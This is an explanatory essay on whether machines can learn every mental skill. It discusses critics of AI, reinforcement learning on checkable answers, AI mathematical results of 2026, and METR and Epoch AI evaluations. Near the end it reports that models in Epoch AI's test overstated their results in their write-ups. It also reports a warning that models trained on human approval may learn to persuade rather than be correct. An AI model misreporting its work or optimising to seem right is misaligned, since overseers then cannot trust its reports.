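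In a Turing test with 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 over a real person as the human 59 per cent of the time. In the first results of the Remote Labor Index, it completed 1.7 per cent of the projects, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. Most people who chat well would also fail most of those projects, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5 is less capable than an ordinary person. But Fable 5.2 completes about 24 times as many projects, and both models write fluent English on almost any subject. A judge who only chatted with them would have little chance of guessing how large that difference is.

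## If language can be learned, can every mental skill be?

Little more than a year of further training and engineering separates GPT-5 from Fable 5.2, and supporters of the learnable-skill argument expect such progress to continue until machines have every mental skill. Their argument is an induction:

1. Critics said that machines would never play chess well, recognise objects, use language or do original mathematics.
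2. Machines learned each of these skills.
3. Therefore they will learn the rest.

The roboticist Hans Moravec illustrated the argument in 1998 by picturing human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. The opposite view also rests on induction, as Turing noted in 1950. People have seen thousands of machines, all limited, and conclude that every machine must be.

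Four successes are less evidence than they seem. A formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next m cases will all turn out like the k cases so far, if we know nothing else about them:

(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1)

If k is 4, the chance that machines learn the next skill is 5/6, or 83 per cent. The chance that they learn all of the next ten is 5/15, or 33 per cent. Both figures are too high, because the formula treats the skills as a random sample. Engineers started with skills that looked possible, and whoever lists the skills afterwards leaves out the ones no machine has learned.

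The induction also can't be used to predict when machines will learn a skill. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Engineers and grandmasters had put in much of its chess knowledge by hand, so it hadn't learned chess the way a language model learns grammar. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, came 20 years later.

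### The critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that skill doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver sees at once what matters on a busy road, and Dreyfus thought this sense of relevance came from having a body and a life in which some things matter. He was largely right about the programs of his day, which ran on hand-written rules. Neural networks avoid that objection because they can learn skills nobody has put into words. Dreyfus replied that countless generalisations fit any set of examples, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and kind of body.

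In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general machine intelligence is impossible because computers can only run mathematical models, while minds and societies are complex systems that keep changing in ways no sample of past data represents. They devoted a chapter to arguing that machines would not master human language. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and judges in Turing tests now often mistake a language model for the human. It may still be impossible to model a conversation exactly, but people converse without being able to predict conversations exactly. The argument is stronger for forecasting wars or markets decades ahead, which people also do badly.

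Yann LeCun disputes the method, not the conclusion that machines could learn every mental skill. In a 2022 essay quoted by The Yale Review, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". A machine trained on video and action still might. Sutskever thinks an AI could learn anything a person can, but he has also said that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Someone who expects better methods can believe both.

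The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more testable claim, that neural networks are good at filling gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he bases this on small networks he trained in the 1990s to copy even numbers written in binary. They could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network trained only on even numbers such as 110 (six) might copy 111 (seven) as 110. Marcus also says that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning, which is the daily work of mathematicians.

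### What made language learnable

Language suited the method of learning unusually well. There was an enormous amount of text, and each prediction could be checked against the next word in it. Text can also be useful despite small mistakes, such as a clumsy preposition in a letter, so a network could improve in small steps and be worth using long before it was perfect. Other skills meet these conditions to very different degrees.

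| Skill | Examples to learn from | What scores an attempt | Effect of a small mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing English | Trillions of words | The next word in the text | Usually slight |
| Naming objects in photographs | Millions of pictures | Labels that people supply | One wrong label |
| Chess | Unlimited games against itself | The result of the game | May lose the game |
| Programming | A great deal of code | Running the program | May break the program |
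| Proving theorems | Far fewer proofs | A check of every step | Ruins the proof |
| Choosing a research project | Few records of the choice | What comes of it, years later | Hard to tell |
| Planning a wedding | Few complete records | The couple, once | Depends who notices |

Chess shows that a machine doesn't need human examples if it can generate its own and there is a way to score them. Errors matter much more in theorem proving than in writing. If a model gets each step of a proof right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. At 99.99 per cent a step, the chance is 95 per cent. A model can therefore seem hopeless at long proofs until shortly before it becomes good at them.

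### Learning from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning makes up for the shortage of examples in mathematics and programming. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training procedure then calculates for each attempt:

adjustment = score − average score

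The two right attempts get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers, without anyone having to show the model a solution.

If all eight attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1 per cent chance of a success among eight, so it would hardly ever learn from that problem. Language helps with other skills here, because pretraining on text full of worked solutions gives the model its first occasional right answers, and reinforcement learning can build on those. As the model improves, it can learn to solve harder problems, including some that no person has solved, as long as something can check the answer.

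Bad reasoning can produce a correct final number. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, so precisely that a computer can verify every step.

Models have improved very quickly under these conditions. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of problems, from undergraduate to research level. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reported that they had reached 94 per cent by September.

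### The unit distance problem

Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős posed an open problem when he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. From any grid point, 12 others lie exactly 5 steps away. Four are straight along the rows and columns. The other eight are 3 steps one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, each point away from the edges has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Larger grids contain distances that arise in more ways, and the number of pairs grows like this, where C is a constant:

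n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

In May 2026 a model at OpenAI proved them wrong. It showed that some arrangements of n points, with n as large as one likes, have at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then found that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and the company had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

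In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and commented on it. A grid point 3 across and 4 up can stand for the number 3 + 4i, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind have their own primes, and Erdős in effect got more distances by using more and more of those primes. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used an endless sequence of larger and larger number systems. Each system gives a grid in many dimensions, and the proof flattens part of that grid onto the plane. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist, but they had used them for other purposes.

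Sawin explains why people missed this. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one, but that gives exactly the result Erdős already had, so there is no hint that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample with number systems of limited size. He had also thought of using systems of growing size, but found the idea daunting because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

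### Does this count as recombining text?

Riley predicted that language models would only ever rearrange existing ideas. In a sense, the model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits his prediction, since nearly all its parts were already in the literature. The Fields medalist W. T. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things until one worked.

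Gowers suggests a way to measure how much was new. Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the list is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly:

2<sup>k</sup> + t

The first term is there because anyone can replace a hint by trying every possibility. One bit of a hint might encode "look for a counterexample". By this measure, a machine that can try a thousand times as many ideas as a person needs about ten fewer bits of hints, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. It still could not find a proof that needs forty bits if all it could do was try possibilities. Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance proof would be fairly short, and those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous 2010 proof about distances quite a bit longer.

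But a system that merely echoed its training text would have tried to prove the conjecture, because that text repeats Erdős's belief that it was true. According to the number theorist Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample. He concluded that such models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed serious time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, persistence with unfamiliar number systems, and expertise in a distant branch of number theory. A person who found the proof this way would also have been recombining known ideas, and nobody would have thought less of the proof for that reason.

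Melanie Matchett Wood cautions against reading too much into the result. She believes the experts who digested the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long on it. Nobody had a reason to assemble them before the model's result. She also points out that a published success doesn't show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof.

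Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an article on that summer's AI announcements, argue that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. For the unit distance proof, this is partly fair if novelty means new concepts, but hard to maintain if it means settling a question that had defeated excellent mathematicians for nearly 80 years. Gowers would have recommended the paper to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation.

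Marcus's claim about formal reasoning is harder to defend. A proof this long works only if its reasoning is sound throughout, and the answer was well outside what anyone had written. He could reply that he has long wanted to combine neural networks with the rule-based methods of classical AI, and that a model which writes proofs for Lean to check is such a combination. But mathematicians checked the original unit distance proof by reading it, and the Lean version came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version that is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems without proving them.

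### The results of autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. It was only the second of the seven to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October, the company released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

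Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the basic assumptions of theoretical computer science, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. In an everyday version, a host has n possible guests and a list of conditions, each with three options, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The task is to find out whether any guest list meets every condition. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible lists, and the best previously known methods needed roughly 1.3<sup>n</sup> steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm needs 2<sup>o(n)</sup> steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it takes fewer than 2<sup>cn</sup> steps however small c is.

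The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. These results also contradicted what most experts had assumed. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would require a much faster algorithm.

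The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any larger number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about the zeros of a certain function, which strictly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count. In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but the attempt improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros obey Riemann's rule, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

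On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician can do with a machine, whereas the unit distance model received no help after it was given the problem.

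The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Several checking programs verified it within a day, but nobody can yet explain it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old kinds. They can't say whether this proof contains either.

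Alessandro Maria Masullo may have solved the problem without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he had written a 900-page draft proof, which mathematicians are still checking. The article also reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These forecasts badly underestimated AI, unlike Simon and Newell's, which expected machines to succeed in mathematics far sooner than they did.

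### Longer tasks

Mathematics is an extreme case, because the problem is exact and the answer can be checked. To compare progress on more ordinary work, the research group METR uses the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. If h is the horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, a simple curve for a task of length t is:

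chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, on the easier tasks of the time, and doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with a day's work. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of under seven hours.

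Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs, because researchers choose tidy tasks that can be scored automatically. His evidence includes internal OpenAI data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. The ratio is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

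The same data also show rapid improvement. In March the agents completed only 23 per cent of those tasks. Over the same months, their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam replies that at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply.

Agents' success at OpenAI also varied by kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Engineers can test code by running it, so having a checkable answer evidently isn't enough to ensure success. An agent that joins a large project may also need to know why colleagues built things as they did, which it can't learn from the tests.

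### Skills that are hard to score

Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where nobody can say exactly what success is, or where it takes years to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. METR tested two such skills. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

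The models are improving, though. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Those ratings depend on a few people's judgement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI ran a harder test of originality in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models were given thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and the chance to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement over the old method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up.

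This failure is surprising, because a training method is easy to score once someone has tried it. But each attempt takes money and time, and there are vastly many possible methods. A model can't make a million attempts, as it can at a short puzzle, so it has to guess well which few methods to try. In Gowers's terms, it must find the hints without searching through all of them.

Baig, Joren and Benton measured that sort of judgement in *TASTE* (2026). They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with 92 pairs the typical error of such a score is:

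√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in most runs of the test, so the best model barely did better than chance. The gap between its score and the human score is more than three times the typical error, so it is probably real. In November Sarah Wang ran the test again with newer models. Two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved at mathematics over those months but showed no visible gain in this skill.

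TASTE also shows why the skill is hard to teach. People disagree with its labels almost a quarter of the time, so a model trained on those labels would learn some of the labellers' errors and preferences. But when experiments return a clear score in minutes, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, a model can already choose them more efficiently than experts do.

Developers can train a model on human ratings when no program can check its answers, but raters can reward only what seems good to them. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The proof checker Lean can expose a bad proof, but no such program exists for bad advice about a merger. A model trained on its clients' approval might learn mainly to be persuasive.

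### How far the induction reaches

The inference from language to other mental skills is strongest for skills where a machine can easily make many attempts and a reliable test can score them. These include games, competition mathematics, much of programming, and the search for proofs and algorithms. It would now be rash to say that machines will never solve a particular problem of this kind.

Even within mathematics, there is more evidence that AI can solve problems than that it can build theories. Daniel Litt points out that in his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people work on long programmes of research that no single proof completes. In May 2026 he judged AI's effect there minimal so far, though he didn't expect that to last. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions as well. His forecast is informed, but it is less certain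 than the forecast that models will keep proving theorems.

For skills such as kneading dough, machines mainly lack recorded examples, which sensors could supply. Very rare diseases provide few examples to record, so extending the argument from language to these cases depends on machines learning to generalise better.

The claim that machines can also learn judgement about research, strategy or other people's plans is a forecast. It depends on transfer, meaning that practice on checkable problems also improves judgement that nobody can check. If transfer happens, developers don't need a score for every skill. The unit distance proof supports this a little, since a general-purpose model questioned Erdős's conjecture without being told to. The better ratings at METR support it too, but the TASTE rerun is evidence against it. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the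 hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The argument would be seriously weakened if several more generations of models made large gains in mathematics and programming but none in choosing research projects, on a test with thousands of pairs instead of 92. Strong support would come from a model inventing a training method as good as a human one it had never seen. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Because they knew of the method, their scores are little evidence of an ability to invent. Each repeat of the test therefore requires a method too recent for the models to have read about.
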